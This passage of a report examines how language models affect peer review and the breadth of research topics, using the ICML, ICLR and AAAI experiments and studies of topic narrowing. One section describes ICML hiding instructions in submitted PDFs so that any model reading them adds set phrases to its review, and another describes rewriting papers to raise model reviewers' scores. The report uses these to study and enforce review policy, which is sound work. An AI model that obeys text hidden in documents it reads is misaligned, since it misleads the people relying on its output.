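Steering recovered almost half of the lost agreement but less than a fifth of the lost variety in ratings and across papers. It made reviews of the same paper even more alike, although a review panel needs reviews that differ.

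The experiment covers one small model from 2024, one conference and two training steps. Two steps are too few to show whether variety would keep falling or level off. Commercial models learn from enormous amounts of other text, so published reviews probably affect them much less than they affected a model trained on little else. The researchers also didn't test whether the lost judgments were good. Fewer scores of 3 wouldn't hurt an unusual paper, but losing the one reviewer in four who sees its promise could keep it from being accepted.

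### Recognizing and breaking the loops

Similarity between papers was rising before ChatGPT, so a further rise wouldn't show that authors are adapting to model reviewers. Comparing drafts with final versions would give better evidence. If papers that received a model's feedback became more similar to each other from draft to final version, while comparable papers without feedback did not, the feedback would be a likely cause. A conference could also check whether features that raise models' scores but not human reviewers' scores spread faster where models help decide which papers to accept. A falling share of papers about the failures of AI models would suggest that authors were also adapting their choice of topic.

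The first loop weakens if authors can't predict who will judge their papers. Baumann and colleagues point out that a rewrite that pleases one human reviewer may not please another, whereas a single rewriting strategy raised the scores that several models gave. They want conferences to test whether a reviewing tool resists such rewriting before the tool influences any decision. Conferences could also give authors a model's comments without a score, so that authors would have less to optimize.

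To test for the second loop, a developer could train two versions of a model, one with recent reviews and one without, and have both review the same unpublished papers. Comparing successive commercial models is less informative because they differ in many other ways. In Guo's tests, the newer Claude version gave far fewer accepting scores than the older one, while Llama's scores moved toward the middle of the scale as it was trained on generated reviews.

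Research on model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated data, suggests how to break this loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes studies in which models declined less when generated data was added to real data instead of replacing it. However, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough.

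Developers would also need to know which reviews people wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies assume that somebody controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has reliable labels. Reviews from before ChatGPT are safe to train on but increasingly out of date, and detectors can miss a model's judgment when a person rewords it. ICLR collects the original texts from reviewers who use a model for writing. Publishing these texts would give developers recent human reviews to train on, provided that the reviewers wrote them themselves before using the model.

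## What happened when conferences allowed, banned or supplied model reviews

Conferences can weaken or strengthen these feedback loops by deciding how reviewers may use models. Several have tested a rule or a tool on real submissions, which gives better evidence than a simulation, but none of the tests measured how unusual papers fared.

### A randomized test at ICML

ICML banned reviewers from using models in 2025. The organizers then surveyed past reviewers about the rules for 2026. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* describes opinion as evenly divided, so the conference had two policies. The conservative policy banned models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or a draft review.

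Authors could insist on the ban and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers, which left 16,877 whose authors accepted either policy. Kim and colleagues randomly switched 1,686 of these to the ban and compared them with the other 15,191.

| Average result | Models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
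| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, was clearly more than chance. Area chairs also rated reviews written under the permissive policy slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage.

In a second comparison, 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy were randomly assigned to one. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper for the 940 papers that had at least one of these reviewers under each policy. The average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

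### Why the averages barely moved

The experiment compared two rules, and many reviewers broke the ban, so these results don't show that model-written reviews have no effect. In the survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. The Pangram detector classed 52.2% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy, so the ban raised that share by only about 15 percentage points.

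Suppose a model-written review scores a paper 0.3 points higher than the reviewer would have without the model. A 15-percentage-point difference in model use would then move the average score by 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 points. Given the number of papers and the spread of their scores, the margin of error was about 0.04 points, so the experiment could have missed such an effect.

Among the randomized papers alone, the gap in the share of human-written reviews was wider (58.8% against 37.0%), and the same calculation gives 0.065 points, a difference the experiment would probably have detected. But both policies prohibited model-written reviews. Much of the extra use under the permissive policy was presumably for polishing and background reading, so the gap in model-written reviews may have been well under 15 percentage points.

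An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects on different papers. If allowing models cut the acceptance rate of the most unusual tenth of papers from 27% to 18%, and raised it for all the others from 27% to 28%, the overall rate would still be 27%. Kim and colleagues did not report how novel the accepted papers were, or how varied the criticisms in the reviews were, under each policy. They could calculate critique overlap, which nearly doubled at ICLR in a year, separately for the two policy groups.

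Earlier observational evidence suggests that model-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used a detector to identify such reviews at ICLR 2024 and found that their scores were 0.14 points out of 10 higher than those in human reviews of the same papers.

To estimate the effect on decisions, researchers matched each paper that had exactly one model-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews. The two papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with a model-assisted review, and 4.9 points higher among borderline papers, whose matching scores averaged between 5 and 6.

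Matching makes the papers comparable but not the reviewers. The ICML experiment avoids this problem by assigning the rule at random. Its result is compatible with the earlier one, because if using a model changes a review's score by 0.14 points, a 15-percentage-point difference in use would change the average score by only about 0.02. The direction of the effect may have changed since 2024, as some newer models score papers much more harshly than their predecessors.

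### Comments for reviewers

At ICLR 2025, people reviewed the papers and a model commented on their reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the tool, which they built from five linked copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It checked reviews for vague criticism, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered, then sent the reviewer private suggestions. They designed it not to add criticisms of its own. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, the tool pointed to a table of Llama 2 results, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

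The researchers selected 22,467 reviews at random for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the others were already good enough not to need it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because only the first figure leaves out reviews that needed no feedback. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions.

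The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues didn't examine unusual papers separately. The tool might help such papers, because explaining "not novel" requires a reviewer to name the earlier work, and the authors can then reply. It might also hurt them, since many of its suggestions were for reviewers to request particular analyses or comparisons.

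Using a model to comment on a reviewer's draft carries less risk of uniform judgments than having it write the review, because the criticisms start with a person. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar optional tool for language technology conferences. Reviewers paste in the weaknesses they have drafted and get comments on them.

### A model review for every paper at AAAI

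The AAAI conference went further in 2026 and gave each of 22,977 papers a model review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 was used to produce the model reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The model examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The model reviews had no scores or recommendations.

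Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. Model reviews averaged higher ratings than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also found them more likely than human reviews to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. 53.9% called the model reviews useful and 20.2% disagreed. Taking part was voluntary, and authors favored the model reviews more strongly than committee members did.

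The most common complaint in the written comments was that the model judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. One author, otherwise impressed, wrote that it could miss "the novelty of work that deviates slightly from mainstream approaches". Only 320 responses contained usable comments, and they don't show that the model treated such work worse than human reviewers did.

Biswas and colleagues' own test also suggests that significance is a weak point. They inserted 783 faults into published papers and had another model check whether the system's reviews caught them. The system found 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. They had told it to ignore preprints when judging significance and to compare each paper only with published work from leading venues. Like ScholarPeer's restricted search, this could miss little-known work that a paper builds on.

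Every paper received a model review, so there was no comparison group to show which papers AAAI would have accepted without one. Of the committee members who answered the survey, 13.8% said the model review had changed their view of the paper. At that rate, the reviews could have affected decisions on many papers, but the survey doesn't show in which direction.

Researchers disagree about whether other conferences should do the same. Among respondents to the ICML survey, 53.9% supported a pilot of labelled model reviews, though most of them wanted it to be opt-in for authors. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official model reviews.

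### Whether conferences can enforce a ban

Rules that allow only polishing are hard to enforce with detectors. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them without changing their content. On their harder test set, which used several newer models, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as fully generated. If reviewers at a large conference polished 30,000 reviews, as the rules allowed, Pangram would wrongly label about 930 of them as fully generated.

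Under a complete ban, polishing a review with a language model also breaks the rule, so flagging a polished review is no longer a false accusation. The problem then is missed violations. Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human. GPTZero classed only 10.5% of them as human, but it also labelled 1% of the unaided human reviews as machine-generated.

Saha and colleagues also had models expand a person's main points into full reviews, and Pangram labelled 92.6% of these as fully generated. Pangram's estimate that models generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 may therefore include many that began with a person's own judgments.

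ICML enforced its ban by another method, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organizers hid text in each PDF instructing any model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation in the whole conference at one in 10,000.

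The method caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting. It rejected the papers regardless of their merits, which also penalized the co-authors of the reviewers who broke the rule.

The 506 were about 5% of the reviewers under the ban, a much smaller share than the 22.5% who admitted using a model in the anonymous survey, which excluded anyone ICML had caught. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the trap only catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and copy its answer, not those who use a model to polish a finished review.

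The permissive policy was no easier to enforce. In the survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under it reported at least one prohibited use. About a quarter (24.2%) had asked a model to suggest feedback, questions or special cases to consider, and 14.8% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses. These uses matter most for the variety of criticisms because the ideas come from the model, even if the reviewer writes every sentence.

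Some respondents concluded that only a complete ban was defensible. Others thought that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors" and wanted conferences to judge the quality of reviews instead. A third proposal was for conferences to supply their own model and record how reviewers use it.

ICLR's rules for 2027 focus on whether the judgments in a review are the reviewer's own, rather than on the wording. Reviewers must submit an initial report, which they may not use AI to fill in. If the final review differs substantially from this report, ICLR treats the mismatch as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's papers. This check is sensible, though a reviewer could still take the initial opinions from a model.

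### How the rules differ

In May 2026, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading conferences on AI and related subjects and 48 leading medical journals for their paper *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026).

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No use of models | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
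| Venue runs its own model-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No rule | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Rules in the middle category vary widely. According to Kim and colleagues, CHI and other Association for Computing Machinery conferences let reviewers use a model for help with language but prohibit them from giving it any of the paper's content. *Nature* lets reviewers enter content into a model if the tool is secure and not public. In 2025, NeurIPS let reviewers ask models about concepts they didn't understand, and ACL Rolling Review permits tools that help check proofs.

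Other venues rely mainly on disclosure. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for its output. QIP, a quantum information conference, has similar requirements in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* and also requires reviewers to evaluate the submission themselves.

These differences could affect a paper that joins two fields. Under NeurIPS's 2025 rule, a reviewer who knows only one of the fields could ask a model to explain the other, but not at CVPR, a computer vision conference that banned models in 2026. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use of models, 15 prohibit uploading the manuscript. This protects unpublished ideas, but it also prevents reviewers from getting help with unfamiliar text.

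### A trial for unconventional papers

Kim and colleagues could get a rough answer about unconventional papers from their existing data by comparing the two policies separately for papers with high and low topic novelty. If a fifth of the randomized papers counted as unconventional, only about 340 of those would have been under the ban, and the estimated extra penalty for unconventional papers would have a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Since the policies changed model use in only a minority of reviews, even a serious bias might not be detectable.

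The 2026 experiment at NeurIPS is better designed to measure use. For each paper, the organizers randomly assign a participating reviewer to work alone, to use the conference's model freely, or to use it with structured guidance. They record every exchange with the model, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind each one is. Reviewers and authors must consent, so the results may not apply to people who distrust the models. The published plan doesn't mention the novelty of the papers, but the organizers could add a measure of it afterwards.

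In a fuller trial, the organizers would score every submission for topic novelty and atypicality before anyone reviewed it. They would then send several thousand papers to two independent committees. In one, three people would review each paper without a model. In the other, two people and a model would each write a review with a score. Supplying the model's review would keep the amount of model use from depending on how many reviewers obeyed a rule, although the organizers would still have to discourage the human reviewers from using their own models.

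The trial would mainly measure the extra penalty for unusual papers, using acceptance rates instead of scores. Suppose it included 5,000 papers, a fifth of them unusual. If each committee accepted 27% of the papers and rejected half of the papers the other accepted, as committees at NeurIPS have done, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points. The trial would probably detect a 5-point penalty but not a 1-point penalty. It would require 10,000 additional human reviews, about 13% of the number that ICLR received in 2026.

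The extra penalty alone wouldn't show which committee was right about the unusual papers. Specialists who didn't know the decisions could rate a sample of those papers. The conference could also accept every paper that either committee chose, so that papers only one committee wanted would get the same publicity. Researchers could then compare those papers' citations and disruption index several years later.

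## Whether the range of research topics is shrinking

If researchers take their projects from the same suggestions, or prefer questions that AI can help with, science could lose variety that fair reviewing can't restore, because reviewers only see work that has been submitted. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI narrows research. It compares papers that use AI with papers that don't.

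### Four decades of AI in the natural sciences

Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize them from titles and abstracts. It picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

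Twelve experts labeled 1,320 papers, and BERT's labels had an F1 score of 0.875 against the experts' majority verdicts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall, the share of papers using AI that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that found 84 of 100 AI papers and wrongly flagged eight others would have a precision of 91%, a recall of 84% and an F1 of 0.875. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that use AI, so the experts' sample probably had a higher share. If so, false alarms could be a larger problem among all 41.3 million papers than the F1 score suggests. But false alarms would tend to make papers that use AI and papers that don't look more alike, so they probably didn't create the difference between the two groups.

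Hao and colleagues also count a wide range of methods as AI. The most common include support vector machines and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Language models appear only in the last few years of the data, and the researchers call their analysis of that period preliminary.

Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior researchers who used it took an average of 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 for the others. These rewards would give researchers a reason to adopt AI even if it harmed their field.

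But productive researchers are also more likely to count as AI users. If each paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of using it at least once, and someone with five would have a 5% chance. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

### What the 4.63% contraction measures

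To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into a text embedding. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the center of each group, and measured the distance from the center to the most remote paper:

extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the embedding of paper *i* and *c* is the average of all the embeddings. After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

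Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by this amount, but they compared two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't narrow the broad one. Science as a whole would narrow only if researchers gave up other topics to work on the ones that suit AI.

Almost any group of papers that share a method would probably look narrow too. A thousand papers that use electron microscopes would leave out most of epidemiology. Comparing AI with another method that spread through the same fields would show whether AI papers are unusually narrow. AI papers also share terms such as "neural network", which can bring their embeddings closer together even when their subjects differ.

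The extent depends on a single remote paper in each sample, so it could stay the same even if a field lost many ordinary topics. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy, which reflects how all the papers are spread out, and again found AI papers more concentrated. The concentration seems real, but it is less clear what causes it.

Researchers' use of AI was related to how much data were available on their topic, but almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. Suppose 30 of 100 geologists study satellite images and 70 study rocks for which data are scarce. If only the first 30 adopt AI, AI papers will cover fewer topics than other papers, although nobody has changed subject. If 20 of the other geologists then switch to satellite images, the field itself has narrowed. Comparing AI papers with other papers can't distinguish these cases.

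Hao and colleagues also found fewer links between papers that cite the same work. If *n* papers cite a work and there are *k* citations among them, then

engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If ten papers cite the same paper, there are 45 possible links between them, so nine actual links give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, which in this example would mean about seven links instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" that gather around popular problems without building on one another's work.

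A widely useful tool would produce the same pattern. A cardiologist and a geologist who cite the same image classifier have no reason to cite each other. The data give this explanation some support, because an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it.

The study also can't isolate the effects of reading or reviewing with a language model. A chemist who asks a chatbot what to read but doesn't mention it in the paper's title or abstract counts as a non-user.

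### When AI leads researchers to new topics

AI can also draw researchers toward neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no similar shift in early drug development.

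Hill and Stein followed the same kinds of research over time, so their result is better evidence of cause than a comparison of AI papers with other papers. But AlphaFold supplied missing data that might otherwise have kept researchers away. A chatbot that summarizes existing papers doesn't supply such data, so the result may not apply to literature search.

Individual AI papers may also be more original than average. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored more than a million publications on combinations of novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best on unusual combinations of earlier work, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new terms.

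This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings. If fifty papers each applied a neural network to a different disease for the first time, each would combine unfamiliar sources, but all fifty would share a method and much of their vocabulary. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a similar result by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI made individual works more creative but less varied as a group. Ding and colleagues also mention evidence more closely related to language models. AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

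Whether AI narrows or broadens research may depend on how capable it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which weaker AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. In these models, only sufficiently capable AI leads them to pursue more novel work. The models are theoretical, but if they are right, results from decades of older methods may be a poor guide to current systems.

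### Narrowing before language models

In 2008 James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, analyzed a database of 34 million articles and found that as more journal issues went online, researchers cited newer work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles. People browsing a printed volume come across papers they weren't looking for, whereas an online search takes them straight to what others already consider important.

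Vincent Larivière and colleagues disputed Evans's claim in 2009, finding that citations had become more widely spread across papers over the twentieth century. If Evans was right, search tools can narrow what researchers read even without language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found that recent adopters of language models shifted slightly toward citing newer but less-cited work. Only the shift toward newer work fits Evans's pattern.

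In 2021 Johan Chu and Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that citations in large fields went disproportionately to papers that were already well known. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields also rarely displaced established ones. If language models increase the number of papers, they could therefore strengthen the position of well-known work even if nobody used the models to read or review papers.

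The most disputed evidence is about disruption. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field, though the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing data had produced much of the decline. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite the earlier work that paper cited, so *b* and *c* in the index are both zero and the score is *a*/*a*, or 1. Suppose 30% of old papers and 5% of recent ones lack references, and every other paper scores 0.02. The average falls from 0.31 to 0.07 although science hasn't changed. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains when they leave such papers out.

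Petersen and colleagues raised the further problem that reference lists have grown longer. Later authors are then more likely to cite something from an earlier paper's reference list, which increases *c*. With *a* = 30 and *b* = 10, raising *c* from 10 to 50 lowers the index from 0.40 to 0.22. Park and colleagues had tested versions of the index that adjust for citation practices and still found a decline. The size of the decline remains in doubt, but language models can't have caused it, because the measurements end 12 years before ChatGPT was released.

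Computer science has narrowed more recently. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, extracted keywords from 7.2 million computer science abstracts and measured how unequally researchers used them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 as a few keywords account for nearly all use. It stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. The rise began in the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and five years before ChatGPT. Researchers were converging on language models and related systems as a research topic, which could have happened even if none of them used a language model to read papers.

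Lu and colleagues also simulated how peer review itself could narrow research topics. Five of the 100 simulated scientists wrote far more papers than the others. Under a rule that required people who submitted more papers to review more, those five gained influence over what was accepted, and the accepted papers reflected a narrower range of tastes. ICLR has such a rule, meant to share the reviewing work fairly. Lu and colleagues offer the simulation as an illustration, not a prediction, but it shows that a conference could narrow its topics even if no reviewer used a language model.

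Evans wrote or co-wrote four of these studies: the one on online journals, the one on large fields, Hao's and Lu's. Duede and Evans's argument about collective certainty implies that the agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Topics since 2022

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change after ChatGPT's release in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They compared randomly chosen pairs of papers from the same field and year by the scientific terms they used. If *p* and *q* are a term's shares of all the terms in the two papers, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

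distance = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

The distance is 0 if the papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. The table gives the yearly change in the average distance, in thousandths. Negative numbers mean that papers became more alike.

| Field | 2015–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
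| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

The range of topics in computer science was narrowing fastest before 2022, and the narrowing slowed slightly afterwards. This is evidence against language models as the main cause, because computer scientists' vocabulary shows the strongest signs of language model use.

Papers in the health and life sciences initially seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but much of this came from standard statements about licensing, publishing and authors' contributions. The table shows the results after Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases. Both fields still narrowed faster after 2022 than before, though not by enough to pass the strict statistical test. They attribute the remaining difference to standard phrases they missed. That is plausible, but three years of data can't rule out a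 real effect. For the life sciences, the margin of error includes a post-2022 narrowing roughly ten times as fast as the earlier one.

The average distance between random pairs of papers can also miss narrowing within specialties. Suppose a field has 100 specialties, each with ten equally popular topics, and that two papers are 0.60 apart if they share a topic and 0.95 apart otherwise. If every specialty lost half its topics, the field's average distance would fall by only 0.00035, about a fifth of the yearly decline in computer science before 2022.

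*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports some sign of narrowing in medicine. The study used embeddings of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science to measure how far each year's papers lay from the center of their field. In medicine, the average distance briefly grew after 2022 and then shrank. Some of the shrinkage could come from models polishing the text, as in Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment. Bao and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say that causal claims need data on who used a language model.

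### Whether models suggest the same ideas

Language models could narrow research more directly by giving many people the same project. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked language technology researchers to score research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. But when Si's team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. An idea can therefore seem new to a reader who sees it once, even though the model might give hundreds of users something similar.

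The 2024 model's ideas also did worse when people carried them out. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea, and others reviewed the resulting papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, which removed the model's earlier advantage. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported on a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work.

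Whether models propose similar ideas seems to depend on the type of model. Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the research puzzles behind recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but withheld the authors' hypotheses. Ordinary chat models, even those built by different companies, proposed similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as the authors' own.

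That result weakens the prediction that models must make ideas uniform, but it doesn't show whether models would choose varied problems, because a scientist had already chosen the puzzle each model received. If a hundred researchers asked a reasoning model for a promising topic, they might still all get the same one and then explore it in many different ways.

The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist. The scientists proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists proposed it, no model did. These hypotheses matter for unconventional work because they can challenge something a whole field takes for granted.

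Even if language models suggest varied ideas, scientists may narrow the range when they choose which to pursue. More than 5,000 scientists rated hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their earlier work and seemed likely to be true, and novelty counted for less than half as much as apparent likelihood. Such preferences could matter more as ideas become easier to produce and scientists have to leave more of them untested. In Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

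A model used to choose among research ideas could add its own bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave model-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the scientists' own. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses and knew where they came from, so their ratings can't show whether Gemini was wrong.

### Data that could separate the causes

To find out whether reading with a model changes what people study, researchers would need to know who used one, for what and when. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) draws on such records and analyzes over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the model to suggest what to investigate.

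If participants agreed, researchers could link these messages to the papers each person wrote before and after sending them. They could then separate people who used a model to find literature from those who used it to write or to analyze data. But a scientist moving into a new subject has more to read, so a change of topic might cause the model use rather than result from it.

Randomly assigning search assistants to laboratories would solve this problem. Some laboratories could get an assistant that always recommends the highest-ranked papers, and others one that varies its choices among equally relevant papers. Two or three years later, researchers would measure how much the laboratories' new projects differed from one another within each group. Tracking how far each laboratory moved from its previous topic wouldn't be enough, because a hundred laboratories could all switch to the same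 subject. Recording which datasets each laboratory could use would help separate the assistant's effect on topic choice from the effect of plentiful data.

The effect of reviewing is easier to isolate, because a conference has both the accepted and the rejected papers. For each reviewing policy, it could calculate

variety retained = average distance between accepted papers / average distance between submitted papers

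Suppose the submitted papers have an average distance of 0.50 under both policies. If accepted papers average 0.49 when reviewers work without models and 0.46 when they use them, the first policy retains 98% of the variety and the second 92%. Authors chose their topics before the conference assigned a policy, so the popularity of AI or the availability of data couldn't explain the difference. ICML's experiment provides the data for a first attempt at this comparison, although it could again miss a small effect.
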